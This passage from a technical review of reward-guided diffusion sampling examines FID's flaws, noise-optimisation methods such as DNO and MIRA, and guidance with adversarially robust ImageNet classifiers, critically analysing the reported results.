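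Precision and recall have their own defects. Lee and Lee cite *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models* (Naeem, Oh and colleagues, 2020) for their definitions, but that paper found that outliers distort the measures, which can also fail to show that two identical distributions match. In *Position*, Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025) ran simple checks on six pairs of such measures, and every measure failed many of the checks.

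FID depends heavily on its reference set. In *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset*, Lee and Pak (2026) increased the number of denoising steps, which generally raised the images' ImageReward scores. FID improved when the reference was a set of faces but worsened when it was ImageNet. With ImageNet as the reference, FID followed recall more closely than precision. Parent FID is therefore especially likely to worsen when guidance reduces variety, even if the individual images improve. This supports using a narrower reference, as Child FID does.

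FID also depends on the number of images, and *Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance* (2026) notes that the resulting bias can affect comparisons between models even at practical sample sizes. The bird benchmark uses the same number of images at every setting, which removes the most obvious source of unfairness, but its values are not comparable with an FID computed from 50,000 images.

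FID can also be exploited in much the same way as a reward. It uses only the mean and covariance of the features, and *MIND* (2026) reports that it can be lowered without visibly altering the images. Chen optimised 512 images, starting from noise, to match the feature mean and covariance of real photographs. These images still looked like noise but had an FID of 24.7, while a fresh set of real photographs scored 58.6. KID also failed to detect them. This is a worst case, because reward guidance does not optimise FID directly. It becomes more relevant if the guiding network's features resemble those used to compute FID, because guidance could then improve both the reward and FID through the same errors.

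## Optimising the starting noise instead of the image: DNO and MIRA

Guidance lets the reward alter the image at every sampling step, and the remedies so far try to limit the damage this causes. Noise optimisation leaves the sampling steps unchanged. Different starting noise gives a different image, so an optimiser can search for noise from which the frozen model generates a high-reward image. Since the model itself generates the Image, the result should be the kind of image it produces without a reward.

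That argument has a gap. Gaussian noise can take any value in principle, but almost all random draws share certain statistics, and the model has been trained only on such draws. An optimiser can find noise that lacks these statistics, and training does not determine what the model generates from it.

### Direct Noise Optimization

Tang, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models with Direct Noise Optimization*, treat the whole sampler as one function $G$ that turns noise $z$ into a finished image. Their method, DNO, solves

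$$\max_z\; r\big(G(z)\big),$$

starting from a random $z$. Each iteration generates a complete image, scores it, and carries the reward's gradient back through all 50 sampling steps to the noise. It then moves the noise slightly in that direction and starts again. Recomputing intermediate results during the backward pass, instead of storing them, keeps memory use below 15 GB.

The reward network therefore scores finished images rather than the blurred clean-image estimates that produce misleading scores in ordinary guidance. However, DNO increases Stable Diffusion 1.5's generation time from the usual 2 seconds per image to minutes.

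Tang and colleagues use a sampler that adds fresh noise at every step, and they optimise this noise along with the starting noise. Stable Diffusion 1.5 works on latents of 16,384 numbers, so the starting noise and 50 later additions give DNO 835,584 numbers to adjust, compared with 16,384 for a deterministic sampler, which uses only the starting noise. The best reachable reward is at least as high as with a deterministic sampler, because that sampler is the special case where the starting noise fixes everything added later. In their tests the reward also rose much faster. But the extra freedom probably also makes the reward easier to exploit, since noise added near the end has few denoising steps after it to remove an unnatural pattern.

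A small example shows that the model does not keep its outputs realistic by itself. Tang and colleagues trained a diffusion model on points in a ring with radius between 0.8 and 1.2, then rewarded samples for being close to (1.4, 1.4), well outside the ring. The closest point in the ring is about (0.85, 0.85), on its outer edge. After 1,000 gradient steps, every sample had left the ring.

Their image example is less clear. They asked for a "black duck", rewarded brightness, and got a white duck after 50 steps. They call this out-of-distribution reward hacking, and the picture is unlikely for that prompt. But white ducks are common in photographs, so in the terms used earlier this is on-manifold reward hacking.

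### Keeping the noise typical

Tang and colleagues blame noise that has drifted into regions that random draws almost never reach. Penalising noise with a low probability density would not help, because the density is highest when every number is zero, and no random draw comes anywhere near that. They check the statistics of the noise instead. They cut its $n$ numbers into $m$ short vectors $z_i$ of length $k$, usually 2, and compute

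$$M_1 = \Big\lVert \frac{1}{m}\sum_i z_i \Big\rVert, \qquad M_2 = \Big\lVert \frac{1}{m}\sum_i z_i z_i^{\top} - I \Big\rVert .$$

For random noise the average is close to zero and the covariance is close to the identity matrix, so both values are small. Two standard inequalities limit how often chance would produce anything larger:

$$p_1 = 2e^{-mM_1^2/2k}, \qquad p_2 = 2\exp\!\Big(-\frac{m}{2}\max\big(\sqrt{1+M_2}-1-\sqrt{k/m},\,0\big)^2\Big),$$

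with each capped at 1. For 16,384 zeros, $M_1$ is 0 and raises no alarm, but $M_2$ is 1 and $p_2$ is about $10^{-282}$. DNO adds $\gamma\,(\log p_1 + \log p_2)$ to the reward, averaged over random shuffles of the numbers in $z$.

Because the penalty is averaged over all shuffles, it does not depend on the original order of the numbers, and the optimiser can rearrange them without changing it. For example, sorting an ordinary noise vector from smallest to largest would produce a smooth ramp that random sampling would almost never produce, but the penalty would stay the same.

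Like DSG's noise sphere, statistics of the whole vector only weakly limit how far the noise can move in one direction. The squared length of a vector of 835,584 random numbers varies by about 1,290 from draw to draw. Moving the noise 36 standard deviations along a single direction adds about the same amount, so the length stays within its normal range.

The penalty helps. Tang and colleagues tested it over 1,000 random seeds with prompts and rewards that conflict, such as a prompt for a black rabbit and a reward for brightness. It slowed optimisation slightly, but the images matched their prompts better throughout, according to CLIP and a separate image–text matching model. They also optimised the aesthetic score, HPSv2 and PickScore one at a time, using the other two as held-out evaluators. The penalty helped less in these tests, but it stopped the other two scores from falling when the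 aesthetic score was the target.

DNO raised the aesthetic score from 5.37 to 5.75 after one minute, 7.20 after three and 8.59 after five. Generating random images for ten minutes and keeping the best one reached only 6.53. With 20 sampling steps instead of 50, DNO fits more iterations into the same time and reached 6.77 after one minute. But a large gain on one evaluator with no decline on two others is weak evidence that the pictures improved that much.

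### High-frequency artifacts and a search over coarse noise

Ye and colleagues applied DNO to SDXL, a larger Stable Diffusion model, with PickScore as the reward. In four examples, the score rose from 21.8–23.5 to 25.1–26.8 over 30 steps, while unnatural noise patterns spread through the textures. Ye and colleagues conclude that DNO's penalty does not eliminate reward hacking. Their evidence is visual and covers a few images, and they do not report how often reward hacking occurs.

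The artifacts look surprising given Ye and colleagues' own theory, which predicts that fine patterns in the starting noise have little influence on the image. Natural images contain much less energy at high spatial frequencies, so the denoiser treats most fine detail as noise and removes it. Ye and colleagues derive that the influence of a pattern with frequency $\omega$ falls as $\omega^{-\beta/2}$. They measure $\beta \approx 1.29$ for SDXL's latents, so doubling the frequency cuts the influence by about 36%. However, DNO also controls the noise added later, which the denoiser has less opportunity to remove, and this could explain how fine patterns survive.

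Their alternative, Spectral Evolution Search, changes only the coarse part of the starting noise. A wavelet transform separates coarse patterns from fine ones, and the method freezes the fine ones, leaving 256 of SDXL's 65,536 latent numbers to search. To search them without using the reward's gradient, the method draws ten candidates and scores the image generated from each. It then fits a Gaussian to the five best candidates found so far and draws the next ten from it.

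With 200 images per prompt, the search raised SDXL's aesthetic score from 5.22 to 6.55 and PickScore from 21.2 to 24.0. Choosing the best of 200 random images gave 6.35 and 23.8, so most of the gain came from selecting among many images. The choice of subspace still mattered. In a separate comparison, searching the coarse patterns gave an aesthetic score of 6.49, compared with 5.96 for the full noise, 5.84 for the fine patterns, and 5.66 for a random subspace of the same size as the coarse one.

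To test for reward hacking, Ye and colleagues optimised each of five rewards in turn and scored the images with the other four. Their method generally beat the competing search methods on both the target and the held-out rewards. They did not include DNO, so the results do not show whether its gains carry over to other rewards. Four of the five rewards also build on CLIP and may share errors. Agreement between them would be most convincing for a method that, like theirs, cannot use their gradients.

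### MIRA and the case for a penalty on images

Zhai, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *MIRA*, argue that a constraint on the noise cannot be enough, because a small change in the noise may cause a large change in the image. They prove a version of this for a toy sampler, $x_{t-1} = \theta x_t + \epsilon_t$, where each $\epsilon_t$ has variance $\sigma^2$. Two starting values $z$ and $z'$ lead to two Gaussian distributions of outputs, and after $T$ steps the KL divergence between them is

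$$\frac{\theta^{2T}(\theta^2-1)}{2\sigma^2(\theta^{2T}-1)}\,(z-z')^2 .$$

With many steps and $\sigma = 1$, the factor in front approaches 1.5 for $\theta = 2$ and 49.5 for $\theta = 10$. It has no upper limit, so no single bound holds for every model.

For any particular model, though, the divergence shrinks to zero as the two starting points approach each other. The proof shows that a sampler could be very sensitive to its starting noise, but not how sensitive real samplers are. It also doesn't apply to DNO's penalty, which lets the noise move any distance from its starting point as long as it looks random. A large change in the image isn't harmful in itself either, since two random draws usually give quite different images for the same prompt. A better reason to doubt constraints on noise is that DNO's statistics fail to detect some departures from randomness.

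MIRA's remedy is to penalise the KL divergence between the images from the optimised noise and those from the original noise. Computing this is infeasible, so MIRA minimises

$$-r(x_0) + \beta\,(S_0 - S), \qquad S = \sum_t \sigma_t^2\,\lVert s(x_t)\rVert^2 ,$$

where $s(x_t)$ is the diffusion model's score, its estimate of the direction in which samples become more probable. $S_0$ is the same sum for the original noise.

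This penalty is only loosely connected to the divergence it replaces, so whether it works is an empirical question. The algorithm computes $S_0$ once and keeps it fixed, so the penalty's gradient only pushes $S$ upwards, and nothing pulls the image back towards the original. The derivation approximates $s$ by the gap between the sample and the mean of its step, divided by $\sigma_t^2$. Each term of $S$ is then the squared length of the noise added at that step, which is a property of the noise and not of the image. The experiments also optimise every noise vector, which leaves no randomness, and the KL divergence between two different fixed images is infinite.

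### What MIRA gains and gives up

Zhai and colleagues compared the methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with 45 prompts, each naming an animal. MIRA and DNO both ran for 50 iterations with 100 sampling steps each, and DNO used its noise penalty. Each column from the aesthetic score onwards shows the reward a method reached when optimising for it.

| Method | Minutes per image | Aesthetic | HPSv2 | PickScore | Brightness | Darkness |
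|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.04 | 5.367 | 0.278 | 20.390 | −0.123 | 0.087 |
| Best of 50 | 1.64 | 6.111 | 0.321 | 21.365 | 0.105 | 0.353 |
| MIRA | 5 | 5.646 | 0.285 | 21.161 | 0.805 | 0.894 |
| DNO | 5 | 9.044 | 0.287 | 25.568 | 0.945 | 1.044 |

Given equal time, MIRA kept 87% of DNO's gain in brightness and 84% in darkness, but only 8% in the aesthetic score and 15% in PickScore. Choosing the best of 50 random images beat MIRA on all three learned rewards in a third of the time. Noise optimisation was worthwhile for brightness and darkness, where random sampling seldom finds the desired images. DNO's HPSv2 result is oddly low. Tang and colleagues reached 0.324 in five minutes, so DNO may have been poorly tuned for that reward.

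DNO raised the aesthetic score by 3.7 points with no visible benefit. The vision-language model GPT-4o, acting as judge, preferred DNO's images to the unoptimised ones for only 42% of prompts, compared with 60% for MIRA and 56% for the best of 50. For brightness, the figures were 76% for DNO, 91% for MIRA and 76% for the best of 50. For darkness, they were 67%, 89% and 61%. With 45 prompts, the aesthetic results are too close to 50% to show that any of the methods helped or harmed the images overall.

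GPT-4o was also instructed to avoid vibrant colours and extreme sharpening and to prefer soft, natural light. These instructions make it good at catching over-optimised images, but they also favour a method that barely changes the images.

People agreed with the judge about DNO. In a study with 100 participants and 50 images, MIRA won 80% of comparisons with DNO on the aesthetic reward. On SDXL, with HPSv2 as the reward and a set of 50 more complex prompts, it won 56%. On SDXL-Turbo, a fast version of the model, it won 63% against ReNO, a noise optimiser for one-step generators. None of these studies included the unoptimised images, so people may have chosen MIRA's images mainly because they had changed less.

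Stopping DNO early would be a fairer comparison. In Tang and colleagues' tests, DNO reached an aesthetic score of 5.75 after one minute, which is higher than MIRA's score after five. If DNO's images at that point were as good as MIRA's, MIRA's penalty would offer no advantage over stopping sooner. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that early stopping preserves the match with the prompt but lowers the reward, but they report no win rate against DNO at equal reward.

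As optimisation continued, the drift in DNO's images grew steadily while MIRA's stayed near zero, but drift was measured as $S_0 - S$, the quantity that MIRA penalises. CMMD, a distance between sets of images based on CLIP features, is a more independent measure. DNO's CMMD from 900 ordinary Stable Diffusion images was 0.281, and MIRA's was 0.063. An optimiser that did nothing would do best on CMMD, so MIRA's low distance has to be read together with its small gain in reward.

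In another test, Zhai and colleagues increased the number of sampling steps and kept the number of iterations fixed. MIRA's aesthetic score stayed nearly flat, while DNO's kept rising, which the researchers interpret as a sign of reward hacking. But more sampling steps give DNO more noise to adjust, which would raise the reward whether or not the images improved.

### Sampling the target instead of climbing the reward

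DNO's objective contains only the reward and a check on the noise, so nothing tells it how much reward is worth a given loss of realism. The reweighted distribution $p(x)\,e^{\beta r(x)}$ sets that trade-off explicitly. Kim, Kim and Park (2025), in *Test-time Alignment of Diffusion Models without Reward Over-optimization*, try to sample from it directly. Their method, DAS, generates several images in parallel and gives them an intermediate target at each step, which *Parallel Tempering Initial Sampling in Inference-Time Reward Alignment* (2026) writes in a form equivalent to

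$$\pi_t(x_t) \;\propto\; p_t(x_t)\,\exp\!\big(\lambda_t\,\beta\, r(\hat{x}_0(x_t))\big).$$

Here $p_t$ is the model's distribution of noisy images. The factor $\lambda_t$ rises from 0 at pure noise to 1 at the finished image, where the target is the reweighted distribution itself. *Diffusion Tree Sampling* (2025) explains that starting at 0 limits the bias from unreliable reward estimates at high noise.

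Each parallel sample first takes a guided step. DAS then weights it to correct for the difference between that step and the target, copying samples with large weights and dropping those with small ones. *Asymptotically Exact Negative Guidance of Diffusion Models via Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2026) states that this correction makes the weighted samples converge to the target as their number grows without limit. Ordinary guidance lacks the correction, so it can overshoot.

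Kim and colleagues report that DAS matches or exceeds the rewards reached by fine-tuning, without losing variety or performance on other rewards. In the time-matched test by Zhai and colleagues, DAS with eight samples beat MIRA on the aesthetic reward for 28 of 45 prompts, a margin that could be due to chance. MIRA did better in about four fifths of the comparisons on brightness and darkness, and it used 9 GB of memory, compared with 24 GB for DAS.

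Eight samples are far from unlimited, and repeated copying can leave them all descended from a few ancestors. Ye and colleagues saw this loss of variety in a related method, although that method takes ordinary steps and DAS takes guided ones. Even perfect sampling of the target would not correct the reward's own errors. *Test-Time Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Null-Text Embedding Optimisation* (2025) goes further, arguing that any method working on pixels or latents, whether it samples or optimises, tends to satisfy the reward through meaningless perturbations. Its own method optimises a text embedding instead.

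### Taking the gradient inside the attention layers

*RadAG* (Jeon and Kim, 2026) restricts the reward's influence to the attention weights in one late block of the network. These weights determine how much each part of an image draws on every other part. RadAG computes the reward's gradient with respect to them, shifts them in the direction that lowers the reward, and moves the sample away from the resulting prediction. The gradient doesn't have to pass through the earlier blocks, so RadAG takes 30% to 65% less time than the other reward-based methods in the comparison.

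Jeon and Kim do not claim that this resists reward hacking, but they report held-out rewards for 5,000 prompts. On the smaller of two FLUX.2 models, guidance with PickScore raised that score from 22.9 to 25.3. ImageReward rose from 1.07 to 1.20, and CLIP and HPSv2 also improved. With the aesthetic reward as the target, FreeDoM raised the aesthetic score from 5.29 to 6.15 but lowered ImageReward from 1.07 to 1.03. RadAG raised the aesthetic score to 6.52 and ImageReward to 1.11.

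Part of the held-out gain may not come from the reward. SEG, which blurs attention by a fixed rule and uses no reward, scored 1.15 on ImageReward for the same model and prompts. On the larger model, it also beat RadAG on Q-Align, a separate quality score, by 3.47 to 3.36. The main comparison does not measure distance from real images, for example with FID, and it tests each method at only one tuned strength. RadAG's gradient may therefore be harder to exploit, or its strength may have been too low for exploitation to appear.

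## Guiding with an adversarially robust classifier on ImageNet

Projection, clean-image prediction and noise optimisation all leave the reward network unchanged. Another remedy is to retrain the network so that its gradient is less exploitable during guidance. Kawar, Ganz and Elad (2022) tried this with an ImageNet classifier in *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance*, building on an earlier finding about adversarially robust classifiers.

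### Training on the worst perturbation

Ordinary training chooses the classifier's weights $\phi$ to minimise its average loss on the training images. Adversarial training minimises the loss on the worst small perturbation of each image:

$$\min_{\phi}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le R}\; \mathcal{L}_\phi(x+\delta,\,y)\Big],$$

where $y$ is the correct label and $R$ limits the size of the perturbation $\delta$. The size is usually either the L2 length, which is the square root of the summed squared pixel changes, or the largest change to any single pixel.

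Training alternates between finding a perturbation that raises the loss and updating the weights to lower it. To find the perturbation, the projected gradient descent (PGD) attack holds the weights fixed and takes a few steps up the gradient of the loss, shrinking the perturbation back to size $R$ whenever it grows larger. An ordinary training step then lowers the loss on the perturbed image, with the perturbation held fixed. Each attack step needs its own forward and backward pass, so adversarial training takes several times as much computation as ordinary training.

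*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) uses a small model to explain what adversarial training changes. Suppose the label is +1 or −1, and one strong feature matches it 95% of the time. There are also 49,152 weak features, as many as the numbers in a 128×128 colour image. Each equals the label times 0.018, plus noise with a standard deviation of 1. A single weak feature predicts the label barely better than a coin toss, but their average is right more than 99.99% of the time, so an ordinary classifier relies on the average. Shifting every weak feature by 0.036 against the label, a small fraction of its noise, makes the average wrong more than 99.99% of the time. For a standard type of linear classifier, Tsipras and colleagues prove that adversarial training makes the classifier rely on the strong feature instead, which gives 95% accuracy with or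 without an attack.

The weak features in this model predict the label, so adversarial gradients can come from weak but real correlations as well as from slopes that training did not constrain. A reward gradient that shifted all the weak features slightly would make an ordinary classifier very confident without changing the strong feature. The model also explains why robust classifiers tend to be less accurate on unperturbed images.

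### Gradients that resemble the class

Tsipras and colleagues then plotted the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. For ordinary networks it looked like noise, but for robust ones it followed edges and other features that a person would consider relevant. They also ran attacks that could change the image much more than those used in training. Against ordinary networks these produced noisy versions of the original image, but against robust ones the results could often pass for another class. Tsipras and colleagues, who had discovered what are now called perceptually aligned gradients, described their experiments as only exploratory, and *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) still noted that claims of human alignment rested mostly on visualisations.

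*Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier* (Santurkar, Tsipras et al., 2019) next generated images from the classifier alone. It fitted a Gaussian to the training images of each ImageNet class, sampled a blurry starting image from it, and followed a robust ResNet-50's gradient towards the class. The resulting images were recognisable and varied, although the classifier was only 45% accurate.

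Santurkar and colleagues' measurements also show that robust gradients can inflate a held-out classifier's confidence far beyond the realism of the images. The Inception Score is high when a standard classifier labels the generated images confidently. Their samples scored 259.0, compared with 233.1 for BigGAN, a leading image generator at the time. But their FID, where lower is better, was 36.0, compared with 7.4 for BigGAN. They attribute the high Inception Score to their samples being essentially adversarial examples, which often transfer to other classifiers.

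*BIGRoC* (Ganz and Elad, 2021) used robust gradients only to refine images that another model had already finished. It runs PGD in reverse, changing each image to raise the robust classifier's confidence in the intended class. The method needs no access to the generator. If the user gives no class, the classifier picks the most likely one.

The refinement overwrites the picture if the limit on the total change is too large and does almost nothing if it is too small. Ganz and Elad chose an L2 limit because it lets the change concentrate in a few places. A limit on each pixel separately allowed changes everywhere and distorted the structure of the image. Refining images from a guided diffusion model lowered FID from 2.97 to 2.53 at 128×128 pixels and from 3.94 to 3.63 at 256×256, and people preferred the refined images in a survey.

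### Why robust training would align the gradient

Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, connect the phenomenon to the data manifold. They call a classifier off-manifold robust if noise normal to the manifold changes its output much less than noise in all directions does. For a small perturbation $u$, the output $f$ changes by the dot product of $u$ and the gradient. With Gaussian noise, the ratio of the average squared changes therefore approaches

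$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x+u_{\text{off}})-f(x))^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x+u)-f(x))^2\big]} \;\longrightarrow\; \frac{\lVert\nabla_{\text{off}} f\rVert^2}{\lVert\nabla f\rVert^2},$$

where "off" marks the normal part. The right-hand side is the share of the squared gradient that points off the manifold. Off-manifold robustness and an on-manifold gradient are thus the same property for small noise. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the gradient $(1, 5)$ has an off-manifold share of 96%. If robust training reduced it to $(1, 0.2)$, the share would be 4%, and guidance would need no projection.

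In high dimensions, the normal slopes have to shrink further. A 128×128 image has 49,152 dimensions, and ImageNet has at most about 43 tangent directions by the estimates cited earlier. For even half of the squared gradient norm to lie along the manifold, a typical normal slope must be about 34 times gentler than a typical tangent one.

The equivalence does not explain why robust training would flatten the normal slopes in particular, since its perturbations can point in any direction. Srinivas and colleagues address this by analysing a related method that penalises the squared length of the gradient, which splits into a tangent part and a normal part. Reducing the tangent part makes real images of different classes harder to tell apart, which raises the classification loss. Real images do not vary in normal directions, so reducing the normal part does not raise the loss. They acknowledge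 that they have no rigorous proof that robust training works this way.

Their experiments on CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32×32 images, fit the argument. They estimated the tangent directions with an autoencoder and trained ResNet-18 classifiers with increasing amounts of robustness. The ordinary classifiers were more sensitive to normal noise than to tangent noise. As robustness increased, the sensitivity to normal noise fell while the sensitivity to tangent noise stayed about the same. With still more robustness, the sensitivity to tangent noise also fell, and accuracy dropped sharply. At an intermediate level of robustness, the classifiers' gradients looked most like a diffusion model's estimate of the direction towards more probable images. A reward network can therefore be too robust for guidance, because it stops responding to the tangent changes that guidance needs.

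Srinivas and colleagues also distinguish the parts of an image that determine its class from those that do not, such as the background when the task is to tell cats from dogs. They prove that a classifier with perfect knowledge of the class probabilities has no gradient in the irrelevant parts. But they note that with many diverse classes, as in ImageNet, the background carries information about the class. Guidance from even an ideal ImageNet classifier could therefore add water behind a ship as well as improve the ship.

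The converse also seems to hold. In *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022) trained classifiers directly to have aligned gradients and found that the classifiers became substantially more robust.

### What the training loss leaves open

Kawar and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to distrust ordinary classifiers. They take it from Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*. A classifier first computes one number per class, called a logit, and then turns the logits $h_j$ into probabilities:

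$$\log p(y \mid x) = h_y(x) - \log\sum_j e^{h_j(x)}.$$

Adding the same function $g(x)$ to every logit leaves the probabilities and the loss unchanged, since $g$ cancels, but it changes the gradient of each logit by $\nabla g$, which can be anything. Kawar and colleagues conclude that ordinary training is insensitive to arbitrary changes in the gradients.

This argument does not apply to guidance as they use it, because guidance follows the gradient of $\log p(y \mid x)$, where $g$ also cancels. Srinivas and Fleuret state that the gradient of the loss stays the same, and Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, derive the same result for the probabilities.

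A weaker version does apply. Srinivas and Fleuret add a ripple, $a\sin(mx)$, to the loss itself. With $a = 0.001$ and $m = 10{,}000$, the loss changes by at most 0.001, but its slope can change by up to 10. Two classifiers that are equally good on any test set can therefore give very different guidance.

According to Kawar and colleagues, adversarial training closes this gap because the attack follows the gradient, so any change in the gradient changes the training loss. But that change can lower the loss. A ripple of height 0.001 raises even the worst-case loss by at most 0.001, and if it sends the attack in a useless direction, the training loss falls. This failure is known as gradient obfuscation. Better evidence for robust gradients comes from experiments in which following them turns images into recognisable members of another class. Tsipras and colleagues argue that obfuscated gradients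 would be unlikely to do that.

### A robust classifier for noisy images

Kawar and colleagues used classifier guidance, the older method, in which the classifier scores the noisy image $x_t$, so no gradient has to pass through the diffusion model. A robust classifier trained on clean photographs would therefore not be suitable. The classifier also receives the timestep $t$, because the proportions of image and noise depend on it.

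One training example goes through four stages:

1. Choose a timestep at random and add the corresponding Gaussian noise to a training image.
2. Attack the noisy image with PGD, using steps of 0.083 and an L2 limit of 0.5.
3. Stop the attack as soon as the classifier gives a wrong answer, or after seven steps.
4. Train the classifier to assign the attacked image to its original class.

With early stopping, the attacks get stronger as the classifier improves. An untrained classifier is usually wrong before any attack, so it first trains on images with only Gaussian noise. Without early stopping, full attacks on very noisy images could make the task too hard to learn at the start.

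In a 128×128 image, Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 per value has a length of about 111, more than 200 times the limit on the attack. If pixel values run from −1 to 1, an attack spread evenly over the image would change each value by less than a third of one brightness level. The attack is effective because it follows the directions in which the classifier's output changes fastest, and random noise has almost no component in those directions.

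Kawar and colleagues trained the classifier on ImageNet for 240,000 iterations of 128 images each, on two graphics cards. It has the same architecture as their baseline, an ordinary noise-trained classifier, so a guided sampling step takes the same amount of compute with either. Only training takes more compute, because each iteration needs up to seven more gradient computations.

### Results on ImageNet

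The diffusion model in the main test already takes the class label as an input, so even its unguided images show the requested class. For each method, Kawar and colleagues generated 50,000 images, 50 per class, with 250 sampling steps for each image. They used the guidance strength that gave the best results for each classifier.

| | No guidance | Ordinary classifier | Robust classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
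| Guidance strength | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| FID | 5.91 | 2.97 | 2.85 |
| Precision | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Recall | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.56 |

Almost all of the improvement in FID comes from guidance. Guiding with the ordinary classifier lowered FID by 2.94, and making the classifier robust lowered it by another 0.12, or 4%. Kawar and colleagues report no repeated runs to show how much of the 0.12 could be chance.

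BIGRoC improved FID more at the same resolution. It took guided images with the same starting FID of 2.97 and lowered it to 2.53, so the robust gradient helped more after sampling than during it. However, BIGRoC optimises the finished image directly against a classifier, and FID is computed from another classifier's features, so some of the gain may come from the same kind of transfer that inflated the Inception Score.

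In the table, recall fell from 0.59 to 0.56 with robust guidance. This could mean that robust guidance reduces variety, but a sweep over guidance strengths gives a different explanation.

| Guidance strength | Ordinary: precision | Ordinary: recall | Robust: precision | Robust: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.82 | 0.56 |
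| 2 | 0.84 | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.47 |
| 4 | 0.86 | 0.37 | 0.89 | 0.39 |

At every guidance strength, the robust classifier matched or beat the ordinary one on both precision and recall. At a precision of 0.86, recall was 0.47 with the robust classifier and 0.37 with the ordinary one. The lower recall in the main comparison therefore comes from guiding twice as strongly. These results are better evidence for robust training than the small difference in FID, although most of the gaps at equal strength are only 0.01 to 0.03.

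Kawar and colleagues regard the robust classifier's best strength of 1 as a sign of better gradients, because it matches the theoretical value. That value applies to an unconditional model, where multiplying the model's distribution $p(x)$ by $p(y \mid x)$ once gives the correct distribution for class $y$. But their diffusion model already generates from $p(x \mid y)$, so the classifier counts the label a second time. If both networks were perfect, the best strength would be zero. Guidance improves FID, so it must be compensating for errors in the diffusion model, and there is no theoretical reason to expect the best strength for that to be exactly 1.

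On CIFAR-10 the benefit almost disappeared. The best FID was 7.58 with the robust classifier, 7.62 with the ordinary one and 7.67 without guidance, each measured on 10,000 images. At a single guidance strength, Kawar and colleagues also compared robust classifiers with 15 combinations of attack limit and number of attack steps. Their FIDs were between 7.60 and 7.67, and some were no better than the ordinary classifier's 7.65.

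### What people preferred

For the human survey, Kawar and colleagues generated 200 pairs of images. The images in each pair shared a class and random seed and differed only in the guidance. Participants chose which image was more realistic and closer to the description, or answered that they were the same. Of the 5,018 answers, 40.4% favoured the robust classifier and 32.4% the ordinary one. Among participants who chose a side, the majority preferred the robust image in 123 pairs and the ordinary one in 63, a split that is unlikely to arise by chance.

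The survey preference is clearer than the FID result, but it doesn't isolate the effect of robustness. The robust classifier's images again came from guidance at twice the strength, which raises precision with either classifier. Someone comparing one pair at a time notices better individual images but can't see reduced variety across thousands. A survey at equal strength or equal recall would have been more informative.

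The ordinary classifier won almost a third of the pairs in the survey, though Kawar and colleagues say it did better in a handful of cases, mostly involving lighting, saturation and focus.

None of these experiments measures reward hacking directly. Kawar and colleagues report neither the guiding classifier's confidence nor a held-out classifier's accuracy, and they give FID on ImageNet only at the chosen guidance strengths. Precision shows no sign of collapsing even with the ordinary classifier, where it was still rising at a strength of 4.

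One likely reason is that the baseline was not very exploitable, because training on noisy images had already smoothed its gradient. The benefit of robust training could therefore be larger for rewards trained only on clean images.

### Later tests of robust classifiers

Later experiments have used robust gradients in another kind of generator and examined much larger robust classifiers. In *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching*, Bojan, Sellam and colleagues (2026) work with flow matching, a relative of diffusion that predicts velocity. They run a trained model backwards from real photographs to get intermediate states that lead to real images. They then train a classifier, which takes the timestep as an input, to distinguish these states from those that occur during ordinary generation. The classifier's gradient nudges each new sample towards the states that lead to real images.

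On CIFAR-10, one such correction lowered FID from 4.34 to 3.57, and five lowered it to 3.47. When Bojan and colleagues removed adversarial training, the gradients became unstable and additional corrections no longer helped consistently. This supports robust training more directly than Kawar and colleagues' comparison, because the two classifiers differ only in adversarial training. But an auxiliary denoising network did slightly better (FID 3.37), and Bojan and colleagues used only that network in their larger test on 64×64 ImageNet images.

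*Diffusion Classifier Guidance for Non-robust Classifiers* (2025) tries to avoid training a special classifier by guiding diffusion with ordinary ones, which were trained on neither noisy images nor adversarial examples.

The largest of these tests examined whether robust classifiers categorize images as people do. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) used four robust ImageNet classifiers with up to 198 million parameters. They searched BigGAN's inputs for images that one classifier confidently assigned to one class and another classifier to a different class, such as a lion and a golden retriever. The search used only the classifiers' outputs, not their gradients. Sixty people then chose between the two classes for a total of 1,008 images.

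Each classifier agreed with people between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time on images built to make it disagree with another classifier. The average has to be about 50% however good the classifiers are, because the two disagree on every image and each person must side with one of them. The majority view of the other participants predicted a person's choice with at least 85% accuracy, so most of the images were not ambiguous to people. Seventeen other robust classifiers, not used in the search, agreed with people 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time.

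This was a worst-case search over eight classes, so it does not show how often guidance would find such images. The classifiers had also trained on clean images, unlike the one Kawar and colleagues built. But every image came from a generator trained on photographs, and at least one robust classifier was confidently wrong about most of them by human judgement. Reznik and colleagues also describe earlier experiments on small images that used gradients in pixel space, without a generator, to make pairs of robust classifiers disagree. People often could not recognise anything in the resulting images. Adversarial training makes a classifier stable under small changes to real images, but guidance starts from noise and can change the whole picture.

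## Combining a robust and an ordinary classifier in counterfactual images

A visual counterfactual is an edited photograph that shows what would have to change for a classifier to give a different answer. If a classifier labels a picture "ladybug", the counterfactual for "weevil" should show a weevil in an otherwise unchanged picture. Developers use these edits to see which features a classifier relies on. Edits that follow an adversarial gradient don't reveal those features, because they change the label without changing anything a person could see.

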